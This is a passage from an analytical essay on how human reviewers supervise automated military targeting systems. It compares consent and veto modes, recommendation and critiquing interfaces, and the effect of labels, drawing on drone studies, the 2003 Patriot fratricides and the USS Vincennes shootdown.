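Studies of people supervising several drones come closer to comparing consent with veto. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) tested manual control, consent and veto with up to four simulated drones. According to Cummings and Mitchell, consent produced the best performance and the best awareness of the situation, but a follow-up in 2004 found no difference.

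Cummings and Mitchell then ran their own test. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes it more fully. Twelve people supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences, with three people at each of four levels of automation. At the highest level, the software armed and fired the weapons itself. A box appeared up to 30 seconds before each action, and the operator could use it to stop the drone. During the mission, a red message with an audible alert sometimes cancelled a target, and firing on that target anyway counted as an error.

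The drones destroyed eight cancelled targets, seven of them in the busier of two sessions. According to the summary of the 2005 report, veto mode led to more of these errors, and Cummings and Mitchell treat them as evidence of automation bias. The results are too weak to support that conclusion. The number of errors did not differ significantly between levels (p = 0.878), and people at the lowest level, who worked from a plain text table of the schedule, also made more errors than the two groups in between. With three people in each group and about three cancelled targets each in the busy session, only a very large difference could have been statistically significant.

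Under heavy workload, operators in veto mode scored significantly better than those at level 4, whose software suggested changes to the schedule, but not better than the other two groups. They also understood the current situation better, probably because they had fewer buttons to press. But an operator can score well overall and still make a few wrong strikes. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that veto mode may be unacceptable for releasing weapons and better suited to reconnaissance.

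Their test can't show whether consent or veto works better, because nobody in it used consent mode. Operators in the other three groups fired the weapons themselves instead of approving a proposal to fire.

### The Patriot batteries in 2003

Mitchell and colleagues place the Patriot air-defence system's highly automated modes at level 6. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in two fatal accidents. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* adds that a third battery mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, investigated all three incidents. Its report, quoted in MIT Technology Review, describes the operating protocol as "largely automatic" and the operators as "trained to trust the system's software".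 According to SpaceNews, the board concluded that the batteries had too much autonomy and that their crews should have played a greater role in choosing targets.

A British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found errors that occurred before the question of approval arose. Energy Daily reports that the battery had not loaded the codes for an identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The software then misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. It used generic criteria and had no data specific to Iraq, where no Iraqi aircraft capable of posing such a threat was flying.

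Published accounts of the accidents suggest that people made decisions, rather than simply sitting by in veto mode while the software fired. According to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), the Patriot crew had 60 seconds to decide what was approaching, which suggests that someone did decide. The AI Incident Database, where The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) is also filed, lists the American pilot's death as following an approval to fire. If so, people gave consent based on a wrong label, much as the airline pilots did.

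Silence can also come from a broken link, which in veto mode has the same effect as approval. According to MIT Technology Review, the batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes that were tracking friendly aircraft and could, in theory, have told them to hold fire. Relying on a distant headquarters to stop a bad strike therefore depends on what the weapon does when the headquarters can't get through.

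According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), a 2003 Army briefing recommended operating the batteries manually and urged the Army to avoid "autonomous fire units". Manual operation gives the crew another chance to notice a mistake, but it doesn't load the missing codes. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the Defense Science Board considered the problem behind the accidents "not exactly a surprise" and wondered why nobody had fixed it.

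### Forty nominations in twenty minutes

A hypothetical case shows how much the default alone can affect which nominations are approved. A reviewer has 20 minutes to review a queue of 40 nominations and needs one minute for each. Four nominations, spread evenly through the queue, are wrong, and she catches 60 per cent of the wrong ones she sees.

She reviews 20 nominations, which include two of the wrong ones. On average she catches 1.2 of these and misses 0.8. She does not review the other 20, which also include two wrong ones.

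| | Consent mode | Veto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations reviewed but missed | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wrong nominations that proceed without review | 0 | 2 |
| Total wrong nominations that proceed | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Sound nominations that proceed | 18 | 36 |
| Nominations never acted on for lack of time | 20 | 0 |

Veto mode lets through three and a half times as many wrong nominations as consent mode, although the reviewer works equally hard and judges equally well in both. But consent mode leaves 18 sound targets alone, and some of them may be launchers that will fire the next morning. Veto mode adds 18 sound strikes and two wrong ones, so a commander who prefers it accepts one more wrong strike for every nine more sound ones.

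The calculation assumes that she never rejects a sound nomination, that nobody reviews the rest of the queue later, and that every nomination has the same deadline. It also assumes that she reviews with equal care in both modes and catches as many errors in the last minute as in the first, although fatigue and the rarity of errors make that unlikely. If the unreviewed nominations could wait for the next shift, consent mode would delay the 18 sound strikes instead of losing them.

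In general, let *N* be the number of nominations, *n* the number she reviews, *e* the share that are wrong and *c* the share of wrong ones that she catches:

wrong nominations in consent mode = *n* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

wrong nominations in veto mode = *n* × *e* × (1 − *c*) + (*N* − *n*) × *e*

The difference is (*N* − *n*) × *e*, which does not depend on her catch rate, *c*. Training that raised the rate from 60 to 90 per cent would reduce the errors in both modes, to 0.2 and 2.2, but veto mode would still let through two more. Only a shorter queue, faster reviewing, more reviewers or more accurate software can reduce the difference.

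A longer queue widens the gap between consent mode and veto mode. If the software produces 80 nominations in the same 20 minutes, eight of them wrong, the number of wrong nominations that proceed stays at 0.8 in consent mode but rises to 6.8 in veto mode. In consent mode, her review time limits that number, however many nominations the software produces.

A second reviewer would avoid most of the trade-off. If she reviewed the other 20 nominations to the same standard, all 36 sound nominations would proceed in consent mode, as many as in veto mode. So would 1.6 wrong ones, which is fewer than in veto mode.

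The best order for the queue also depends on the default. Suppose confidence scores are informative, so that three of the four wrong nominations are in the less certain half of the list. In veto mode, the reviewer should start with that half. She would miss 1.2 of the three and never see the fourth, so 2.2 wrong nominations would proceed, compared with 3.4 if she started with the most certain half. In consent mode, she should start with the most certain half, because nominations she doesn't reach don't proceed. She would then let through only 0.4 wrong nominations and 19 sound ones. Changing the default without changing the order could therefore make reviewers' time much less useful.

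### When approval becomes routine

Consent mode protects people only if the reviewer is willing to leave nominations unanswered, and she may not be if her superiors measure her by how many she clears. Suppose she spends 30 seconds on each nomination instead of a minute, gets through all 40 and catches only 30 per cent of the wrong ones. Then, on average, 2.8 of the four wrong nominations proceed, along with all 36 sound ones. This is the same result as in veto mode, except that the log now contains a human approval for every strike.

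Small features of the screen can also push the operator toward approval. If the "approve" button is already selected, pressing Enter authorises the strike. The system is still at level 5, because it can't act without her approval, but agreeing takes less effort than refusing, and the preselection looks like advice. A designer could leave both buttons unselected and make them equally easy to press, as in the no-default group of the organ-donor experiment.

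Filling in a form for someone can also weaken the check. In a 1999 simulator study that Olson describes, some pilots had a system that automatically loaded air traffic control's instructions into the flight computer. They were less likely than the other pilots to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above the one they were flying at. Typing in the number would have made them read it. A reviewer who enters a target's coordinates or chooses the munition herself may notice an error for the same reason, though she will also introduce some errors.

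Batch approval is the most extreme case. Suppose the software lets the reviewer approve every nomination scoring above 0.80 with one click. In the six-item queue, that click approves A, B and C. If the scores are calibrated and the errors independent, the chance that all three labels are right is 0.92 × 0.88 × 0.81, or about 66 per cent. What feels to her like a single decision therefore has about a one-in-three chance of approving at least one wrong target.

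In the longer queue, she could review 20 nominations properly and then approve the remaining 20 together in the last few seconds, which would again result in 2.8 wrong strikes. A batch button for rejecting or postponing nominations carries much less risk of a wrong strike, so a designer who wants to save time could offer that and require a separate decision for each approval.

### When waiting costs lives

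Veto mode is easiest to justify when missiles are incoming. Suppose three tracks appear on an air-defence screen, each a minute from the base, and the crew needs 40 seconds to check one. In consent mode, the crew can authorise only one interception before the other two arrive. In veto mode, the battery engages all three unless the crew finds a reason to stop it. The Defense Science Board acknowledged this argument when it wrote that a system facing heavy missile attacks would need to be largely automatic. Fox News reported that the Patriots appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the invasion.

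The argument depends on what else is in the sky. If *p* is the chance that an unchecked track is a missile, firing by default saves more lives than it costs when:

*p* × lives a missile would take > (1 − *p*) × lives aboard a friendly aircraft

If a missile would kill 20 people and an aircraft carries two, firing is better whenever *p*, the probability that the track is a missile, is above 2/22, or about 9 per cent. During a heavy missile attack, most tracks might be well above that threshold. Over Kuwait in 2003, coalition aircraft were constantly returning from Iraq and no Iraqi aircraft posed the threat the software had identified, so *p* for an unchecked track of that kind might have been far below 9 per cent. Whether firing should be the default could therefore change from one night to the next, so a battery needs a clear rule for when to switch modes and someone responsible for switching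 back.

Few nominations in a target queue resemble an incoming missile. An ammunition store will still be there in an hour, so the reviewer loses little by leaving the nomination unanswered. A rocket launcher preparing to fire is more urgent, but attacking it may endanger six civilians, whereas the calculation for the missile included only the lives aboard an aircraft.

A designer could allow veto mode for missiles and require consent for everything else. This would confine the risk to the cases where speed matters most, but the software would first have to distinguish missiles from other targets, and the battery that destroyed the Tornado had classified the aircraft as a missile.

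## Is it better for software to recommend or to criticise?

Consent and veto modes determine what happens when a reviewer does nothing. When she responds, her decision also depends on whether the software gave her facts, a proposed strike or comments on her own plan.

Nomination F in the invented queue is a building that the software labels a drone workshop, with a confidence score of 0.66. It could reach her in four ways:

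| Design | What the software shows | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Status display | Vans deliver small electric motors, chairs stand in the yard, and the latest image is 19 days old | Works out what the building is and what to do about it |
| Recommendation | "Strike F tonight", with a choice of munition | Accepts, changes or rejects the proposal |
| Critiquing system | Nothing until she drafts a decision, then "Your latest image is 19 days old" | Drafts a decision, reads the comments, and revises or confirms it |
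| Evidence for and against | The motors support "drone workshop" and the chairs count against it, with a matching list for "furniture workshop" | Compares the explanations and decides |

All four designs can use the same data and the same model. They differ in how much of the reasoning the software does and whether the user sees its output before or after committing to a view.

### Facts or instructions

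For decades, researchers have compared software that provides information with software that makes recommendations. In *Status or Recommendation* (1990), Crocoll and Coury gave people in a simulated aircraft-identification task either information about the aircraft or a recommendation. Both helped when accurate, but inaccurate recommendations harmed performance more than inaccurate information did.

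In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) found the same pattern among pilots. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice built up on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display describing the icing, and nine had a command display with instructions for responding to it. Pilots with either display handled the ice better than the unaided group when the information was right, but worse when it was wrong. The drop in performance from wrong information was particularly large with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

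A status display can therefore be unsafe even though it leaves the decision to the pilot. If F's screen shows "drone motors" when the crates contain motors for reclining chairs, the reviewer will reason carefully from a false premise. But she still has to connect the motors to the rest of the evidence, and while doing so she may wonder whether they are for chairs. An instruction to strike lets her skip connecting the evidence.

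The closest of these experiments to targeting is *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007). Eighteen people matched enemy targets with friendly units that could attack them. One aid only organised the relevant information. Three others recommended pairings, as a full ranked list, a shortlist or a single best choice. People decided faster with reliable automation. When the aids were usually right, their occasional errors reduced accuracy more with all three kinds of recommendation than with organised information. When the aids were wrong more often, their errors reduced accuracy with both recommendations and organised information.

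So a ranked list can have the same weakness as a single recommendation. As in the review by Lyell and Coiera, people seemed to rely more on aids that were usually right, so there is still a case for a status display even if the software improves. Eighteen participants are too few to estimate how much more a trained officer would rely on such aids.

These results allow a simple test of which design is more accurate. Let *r* be the chance that the software is right. Recommending beats showing status when:

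*r* × extra accuracy when it is right > (1 − *r*) × extra errors when it is wrong

If a recommendation doesn't improve accuracy when it is right, a status display leads to more accurate choices unless the software never errs. The main reason to recommend would then be speed.

### Pilots who drew their own routes

A recommendation can also improve accuracy if the person would struggle to find a good answer alone. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested this with 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying experience and had to reroute flights around storms. Ten had to sketch their own routes, and the computer calculated the fuel use and arrival time. Another ten could also ask the computer to suggest a route. The last ten had both tools and automatically saw a suggested route at the start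 of each case.

In one case, the computer suggested flying north of the storm, where the winds were better. The suggestion appeared automatically for ten pilots, and all of them went north, as did nine of those who could request it. Four of the ten who had only the sketching tool went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 per cent more fuel. Three in that group had not looked at the wind map.

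In another case, the suggested route passed between two severe thunderstorms because the computer treated the weather forecast as certain. The computer automatically showed this suggestion to ten pilots, and four of them chose the route, compared with three who could ask for suggestions and one who could only sketch. With groups this small, the gap between four and one could easily be due to chance. If the two designs made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 30 per cent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test.

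The pilots who accepted the bad route were still thinking about their choice. Nine of the ten pilots given automatic suggestions explored more than one general direction in detail, more than in either of the other groups. But several rejected the better western route because of moderate turbulence late in the flight, then fell back on the computer's eastern route without considering what would happen if the forecast there was wrong. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route to the one he had chosen.

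Sketching led some pilots to notice the uncertainty that the computer had ignored. In the first case, they had to zoom in on a waypoint to choose the next leg of their route, and the screen then showed how close the storm was. Six of the ten kept further away from it than the computer's route did. Most pilots who were given the computer's suggestions looked at the national map, saw a line that cleared the storm and accepted it. Layton and colleagues conclude that "overreliance" is too shallow an explanation, since the tool had changed which part of the map people looked at.

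A reviewer who draws the boundary of F on the image herself, or enters its coordinates by hand, may notice something, such as a school bus at the gate, that she would miss if the software had already drawn the box.

Planning a route by hand doesn't guarantee a good one, though. The one pilot in the sketching group who flew between the thunderstorms ended up there by choosing one waypoint at a time, without comparing whole routes. Another went so far around the storms that he used 24 per cent more fuel than he would have on the western route.

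The two cases give rough numbers for the test above. The automatic suggestion prevented four inefficient choices in ten when it was good and added three dangerous choices in ten when it was bad. If both mistakes mattered equally, suggesting would be better whenever 0.4*r* > 0.3(1 − *r*), which means the software is right more than 43 per cent of the time. If flying between thunderstorms is ten times as bad as wasting eight minutes, the software has to be right more than 88 per cent of the time. If it is a hundred times as bad, the threshold is nearly 99 per cent.

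Two cases and 30 pilots are too few to establish a real threshold, but the calculation shows why the accuracy a headquarters should demand depends on how much worse it considers a wrong strike than a missed target. Software that is right 90 per cent of the time would justify automatic suggestions if the headquarters considers a wrong strike ten times as bad as a missed target, but not if it considers it a hundred times as bad.

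### Comments on a draft

The best evidence for critiquing systems comes from medical laboratories. Before a transfusion, a technologist may have to work out which antibodies are in a patient's blood, because the wrong donor blood could cause a dangerous reaction. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) compared technologists who had a critiquing system with others who had no decision support. Those with the system misidentified fewer antibodies across four cases, and the probability of such a large difference arising by chance was below five in a million.

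*Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support*, a fuller account from 1999, includes a case that the program's knowledge did not completely cover. Technologists who had the program did no worse on this case than those who didn't. This is encouraging, because pilots given inaccurate aids in the icing experiment did worse than those given none. But this was only one difficult case, and missing knowledge may do less harm than a confident wrong comment.

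The comparison also doesn't show that criticising is better than recommending, because the control group had no help. A program with enough knowledge to correct a technologist's mistakes might have done as well by proposing the answer. To find out, researchers would have to present the same knowledge as criticism and as recommendations, and include cases in which it was wrong.

*Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) traces brittleness to designers' inability to anticipate every situation. The usual protection is to keep a person in the loop, and a critiquing system strengthens it by requiring that person to reach a view first. But a critiquing system can also be brittle. In the thunderstorm case, a program that treated the forecast as certain would have found nothing wrong with the dangerous eastern route, and it might have warned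 pilots about turbulence on the safer western one.

Nomination F could go wrong in the same way. If the software has mistaken a furniture factory for a drone workshop, it won't flag a problem when the reviewer drafts a strike on the building. She may take the lack of a warning as confirmation, although it results from the same mistake. Checks that don't depend on the label, such as comparing the coordinates with a no-strike list or looking at the age of the imagery, would be more useful here.

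A critiquing system can also interrupt too often. Suppose a reviewer drafts 100 decisions and ten are wrong. The program flags eight of the wrong ones, but also flags a tenth of the 90 sound ones, so she receives 17 comments, of which eight are justified. A more skilled colleague who makes only two mistakes in 100 would receive about 11 comments, of which fewer than two would be justified on average, so the most skilled reviewers would have the most reason to start ignoring the program.

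Criticism is also hard to time. If the program waits for a complete draft, the reviewer may have matched a munition and sent the file to a lawyer before she learns that the image is too old. Commenting on each step would catch the problem sooner, but it would also interrupt her when she was about to check the date herself. A designer could have the program show urgent facts immediately and hold the rest until the draft is complete. For moving targets, comments that arrive after the aircraft has left are useful mainly for training.

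### Making people think first

A designer can keep the recommendation but make the reviewer think before using it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call such measures cognitive forcing functions. Their 199 participants chose ingredient substitutions for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to ask for its recommendation, some had to wait for it, and others had to make their own choice before seeing it.

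These measures reduced how often people followed wrong recommendations, compared with showing recommendations and explanations straight away. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The measures also helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than others, so they may help least those who tend to accept recommendations without much thought.

Users' preferences are therefore a poor guide to which design an armed force should buy. The airline pilots praised the route-planning tool, and one said, "I wish we had something like this now." They had reason to like it, because it helped them find good routes, but their praise was not evidence that they could recognise the bad routes it recommended.

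Making reviewers pause to think can also reduce overall accuracy if it leads them to reject good recommendations. Suppose software is right about 90 nominations in every 100. Without a pause, the reviewer accepts 98 per cent of its correct recommendations and 70 per cent of its wrong ones. With a pause, she accepts 95 and 50 per cent. For every 100 nominations, she approves two fewer wrong strikes but rejects 2.7 more correct ones, so she makes more mistakes in total. A headquarters that considers wrong strikes worse than missed targets might still want the pause.

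The type of pause also matters. A compulsory 30-second wait delays an officer as much for an obvious tank as for a doubtful workshop, and she could spend it answering a radio call. If the software asks for her own answer first, she can't avoid making some effort. However, the experiment tested food choices, which are very different from targeting, and we can't estimate from it how officers would respond after the hundredth forced pause of a shift.

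### Evidence for both sides

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller objects that explaining a recommendation still directs people's attention to the machine's chosen answer. He proposes an alternative called evaluative AI, in which the person decides which hypotheses to consider and the software provides evidence for and against each one. The software doesn't have to recommend any of them.

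One way to build this is to calculate the weight of evidence, which measures how strongly a clue favours one hypothesis over another:

weight of evidence = log₂(chance of the clue if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of the clue if the alternative is true)

For nomination F, suppose that motor deliveries are four times as likely at a drone workshop as at a furniture workshop, while chairs in the yard are half as likely. The weights are +2 for the motors and −1 for the chairs, for a total of +1. If the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand and the clues are independent, the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of a drone workshop, or a probability of 67 per cent. This is close to F's displayed score of 0.66.

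A single clue with a weight of +1 would give the same probability. With only one weak clue, the reviewer should look for more information of any kind, but the conflict between the motors and the chairs gives her a specific question, and she could have someone find out who ordered the motors. A score or recommendation alone would hide this difference.

In *Towards the New XAI*, Thao Le, Tim Miller and colleagues (2024) found that participants who received evidence for and against hypotheses made more accurate decisions overall than those who received recommendations. They relied less on the machine when it was wrong, but were also slightly more likely to miss out on its help when it was right.

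In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025), Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues had people make investment decisions with two AI systems. One recommended investments, and the other did something closer to criticising, by responding to reasons that the participants had written themselves. The system that responded to reasons fitted better into people's own thinking and led to slightly better outcomes, but the one that recommended investments took less mental effort and gave people more new ideas.

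This is only modest support for criticism in targeting, because investors choose when to trade and do not work under fire. But it does identify a drawback that the blood-typing experiment could not: a program that builds on a reviewer's reasons may improve the plan she already has while giving her less help to think of another.

Showing evidence for both sides also has weaknesses. The reviewer may ask only about the hypothesis she favours, and the software still selects and weighs the clues. If it misses a fence that now separates a school from a military base, the fence will appear in neither list. Two columns of equal length can also make a well-supported identification look evenly balanced. Showing the weight given to each clue would help, as long as the reviewer understands the weights and the developers have estimated them from cases like hers.

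Research on medical software suggests a risk of judging these designs too narrowly. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) argues that evaluations of clinical decision support concentrate on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance, and that this focus partly explains the disappointing record of explainable AI in healthcare. An evidence display might leave a reviewer's decision on F unchanged but prompt her to ask for a newer photograph, a benefit that a count of approvals and rejections would miss.

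### When each design wins

None of these experiments tested all four designs on the same task. A hypothetical case can still show how accuracy and time limits would affect the choice between them. Take the earlier queue of 40 nominations, of which four are wrong, and a reviewer with 20 minutes. Suppose that slower designs help her catch more errors, and that she approves every sound nomination she reviews. The first two columns of figures are invented, and the rest follow from them:

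| Design | Time per nomination | Wrong nominations caught | Nominations reviewed | Sound strikes, consent mode | Wrong strikes, consent mode | Wrong strikes, veto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 30 seconds | 30% | 40 | 36 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Status display | 60 seconds | 60% | 20 | 18 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Critiquing system | 100 seconds | 80% | 12 | 10.8 | 0.24 | 3.04 |
| Evidence for and against | 150 seconds | 90% | 8 | 7.2 | 0.08 | 3.28 |

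In consent mode, the best design depends on how many missed targets a commander would accept to avoid one wrong strike. With these figures, recommending is best if that number is below 9, a status display from 9 to about 13, criticism from about 13 to about 22, and the evidence display above that.

More accurate software shifts these boundaries in favour of recommending. If *e* is the share of nominations that are wrong, recommending beats a status display in this example when the commander would accept fewer than (1 − *e*)/*e* missed targets to avoid one wrong strike. That limit is 4 when 20 per cent of nominations are wrong, 9 at 10 per cent and 99 at 1 per cent. The formula assumes that she still catches 30 per cent of errors when they become rare, which is optimistic.

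The ranking of the designs changes if the reviewer has enough time. In 100 minutes, she could finish the whole queue with any of them, and all 36 sound strikes would go ahead. There would be 2.8 wrong strikes with recommendations, 1.6 with a status display, 0.8 with criticism and 0.4 with the evidence display. The evidence display, though slowest, would be the best design in this example, but it would lose some of its advantage if it also led her to reject sound nominations.

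The result reverses in veto mode when time is short. With the evidence display, she catches the largest share of errors among the nominations she reviews, but the most wrong strikes go ahead overall because 32 nominations are never reviewed. A headquarters that adds a careful review screen without switching to consent mode or adding reviewers could strike more wrong targets than before.

The headquarters could use different designs for different nominations. It could show status first, run quick automatic checks on every draft approval, and reserve the evidence display for nominations such as F, where the clues conflict. Checking only approvals would save time on draft rejections, but it would not recover targets that the reviewer had wrongly rejected.

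## Do labels and wording change the decision to strike?

Every screen that shows a nomination has to name the target and describe the risks of striking it. A category label, such as "rocket launcher", can change what the reviewer thinks the object is. A gain or loss frame, which describes the same outcome in terms of what is gained or what is lost, can change how she values that outcome.

As in the air-defence example, whether to strike depends on the chance that the target is genuine and on how the harm of a wrong strike compares with the good of a correct one. A label affects the reviewer's estimate of that chance, while a frame affects how she weighs the harm against the good. If she thinks a wrong strike does six times as much harm as a correct one does good, she needs the chance to be above 6/7, or about 86 per cent. If different wording makes the harm feel twelve times as great, she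 needs about 92 per cent. So if she thinks a target is 90 per cent likely to be genuine, she would strike it under the first wording but not under the second.

### Reading an image through its label

Suppose the image behind nomination A in the invented queue shows a truck with long shapes under a tarpaulin. They could be launch tubes or drainpipes. The label "rocket launcher" gives the reviewer a reason to look for a launcher's other features, such as stabilising legs, and to interpret the shapes as tubes when she might otherwise have taken them for pipes.

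Some of the label's influence is legitimate. Suppose an analyst first thinks a launcher and a pipe truck equally likely, and the software is three times as likely to apply the label to a launcher as to a pipe truck. The label then justifies odds of 3 to 1 that the vehicle is a launcher, or 75 per cent. If the shapes in the image are equally common on both kinds of truck, they should not change that figure. But if the label makes her see the shapes as twice as likely on a launcher, she arrives at 6 to 1, or 86 per cent. The extra 11 percentage points come from her reading of the image, which contains no new evidence.

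Labels also differ in how much they describe. If nomination D is labelled "air-defence radar", the reviewer knows what it is supposed to be and can check the image for an antenna. "High-threat emitter" is a less specific description and adds a judgement about how dangerous the object is, which is harder to check.

### The Australian experiment

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested whether labels change decisions to shoot. Using a mouse, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy aimed a simulated remote weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They had orders to open fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

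Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In half of them, a person in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other half, a man or woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Some clips had correct or incorrect on-screen labels that imitated object-recognition software, and others had no labels. Shooting was the right decision if the person had a weapon.

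Labels had no significant effect on the first 54 cadets. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred it for another 27. Labels still made no significant difference:

| Label on the clip | Correct decisions, clear footage | Correct decisions, blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| Incorrect | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |

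The report attributes these percentages to the cabin clips alone, but they match its overall success rates of 77.6 and 69.4 per cent, so they almost certainly cover both kinds of clip.

Dobos and colleagues offer two explanations in the journal version of the study. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. People may also trust what they see for themselves more than information from an unfamiliar system.

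The experiment's design supports the first explanation, because half the labels were incorrect. If a cadet is 60 per cent sure that a person is holding a rifle, a "camera" label that is right half the time should not change her estimate, whereas one that is right 80 per cent of the time should lower it to about 27 per cent. Many cadets said that they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake, which was sensible in this experiment. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest using labels that are 80 per cent accurate in future work.

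The cadets' trust in what they saw was less justified. The researchers' model predicts that cadets would decide correctly only 32 per cent of the time when clear footage with an incorrect label showed a person in military clothes carrying the camera, which had an unusual shape. The predicted figure was 94 per cent when the person carried a rifle instead. Even cadets who had decided wrongly remained highly confident.

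The report nevertheless concludes that cadets hesitated to shoot. For the clear footage, it treats 96.1 per cent as the success rate in clips where withholding fire was correct, and 68.9 per cent as the rate where shooting was correct. That conflicts with the poor results for the camera. A caption indicates that the percentages group clips by what the cadets did, so 68.9 per cent is the share of their shots that were justified. On that reading, they shot about 40 per cent of the unarmed people in the clear footage and about half in the blurred footage, which left many mistakes for correct labels to prevent.

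The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect. If the clips were evenly divided among the three label conditions and each decision was independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the benefit of a correct label over an incorrect one runs from about −5 to +11 percentage points in the clear footage and from −15 to +9 in the blurred footage. Reliably detecting a rise in correct decisions from 70 to 75 per cent would take about 1,250 decisions in each condition, compared with 108 in the blurred round.

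The blurred round could establish little, since even large differences could fall short of statistical significance. For a person in military clothes with a rifle, the model predicts 87 per cent correct decisions with an incorrect label and 70 per cent with no label, but this difference was not significant. It may be due to chance, or perhaps any label drew attention to what the person was holding.

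The cadets thought labels mattered more when they couldn't see well. In the blurred round, they said correct labels had helped them in 37.7 per cent of cases and incorrect ones had hurt them in 45.2 per cent. Their decisions don't confirm this. People are poor judges of such influences, as the lawyers showed when they dismissed the influence of their own dice throws.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that labels don't have a very large effect when they are unreliable and the viewer has 20 seconds to watch the scene. It is much weaker evidence about an analyst who has spent weeks using labels that are nearly always right.

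### The "F-14" on the Vincennes

The crew of the USS Vincennes had far less time and no view of the aircraft. On 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared military and civilian airfield. About seven minutes later the captain decided to fire, and the ship's missiles killed all 290 people on board.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes how the crew came to label the airliner an F-14. Under the crew's standing rules, an operator classified the track as "unknown, assumed enemy" once it was over water. The identification supervisor then briefly saw a transponder code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had left his equipment pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds, so the signal may have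 come from a military aircraft on the ground. He announced an F-14, and another operator attached that label to the track on the large screen in front of the captain.

From then on, what the crew reported diverged from what the ship's Aegis combat system recorded:

| | Some crew members' accounts | Recorded data |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | A military code associated with F-14s | A code in the mode that civilian aircraft use |
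| Altitude near missile launch | About 7,800 feet and falling | About 12,950 feet and rising |
| Speed near missile launch | About 445 knots | About 385 knots |

The investigators consulted a psychiatrist and a physiologist about the difference and concluded that the operator who reported the descent had probably distorted the data unconsciously to fit what he expected. They called this "scenario fulfillment". The captain's air-warfare adviser passed on the reports without checking the altitude on his own console.

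The large screen made that mistake easier. Operators could attach a label of up to 24 characters to a track, but the screen couldn't show the track's altitude in real time. The captain could therefore see "F-14" at a glance, while the best evidence against that label was on smaller displays that he usually left to others.

Accounts have differed from the start on whether the crew followed the machine or ignored it. The Los Angeles Times' *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says* notes that critics first suspected Aegis had malfunctioned. Time's *blaming men not machines* then reported from leaked findings that the sailors had misread accurate radar data. The account mentioned earlier goes further, saying that the crew rejected the system's correct identification.

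The official record doesn't support that last version. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. The crew ignored the system's altitude data and followed a label that one of them had entered as a guess, which looked as official on the screen as a measurement.

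Crowe also doubted that the label changed the outcome. He argued that without it the aircraft would have remained "unidentified, assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. It was flying towards the ship from a military airfield during a battle and didn't answer warnings. Crowe thought the false altitude reports were unlikely to have been decisive either.

He considers each error separately, although one probably led to the other. If the operator misread the altitude because he was convinced he was watching an F-14, there might have been no reports of a diving aircraft without the label. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the last of those reports "may have been pivotal". The US Department of Defense's investigators also believed that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

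Not everyone accepted the label. An officer on the Vincennes said the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain of a nearby American ship, the USS Sides, judged that the aircraft was not a threat, partly because of its path and the lack of radar emissions. But unlike the captain of the Vincennes, he was not fighting gunboats, and he had a different view of the aircraft's course.

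The US Department of Defense investigation recommended an option to show altitude on the large screen. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the defence secretary announced changes to the displays. A target queue could similarly record who or what assigned each label and place the strongest contrary evidence beside it. For the truck in nomination A, the queue might show "label assigned by software; no stabilising legs visible".

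### Lives saved and lives lost

Psychologists have studied framing much more than they have studied military labels. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One group read about lives saved and another about deaths:

| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Chose the certain option |
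|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | 200 people will be saved | One-third chance that all 600 are saved, two-thirds chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Losses | 400 people will die | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 do | 22% |

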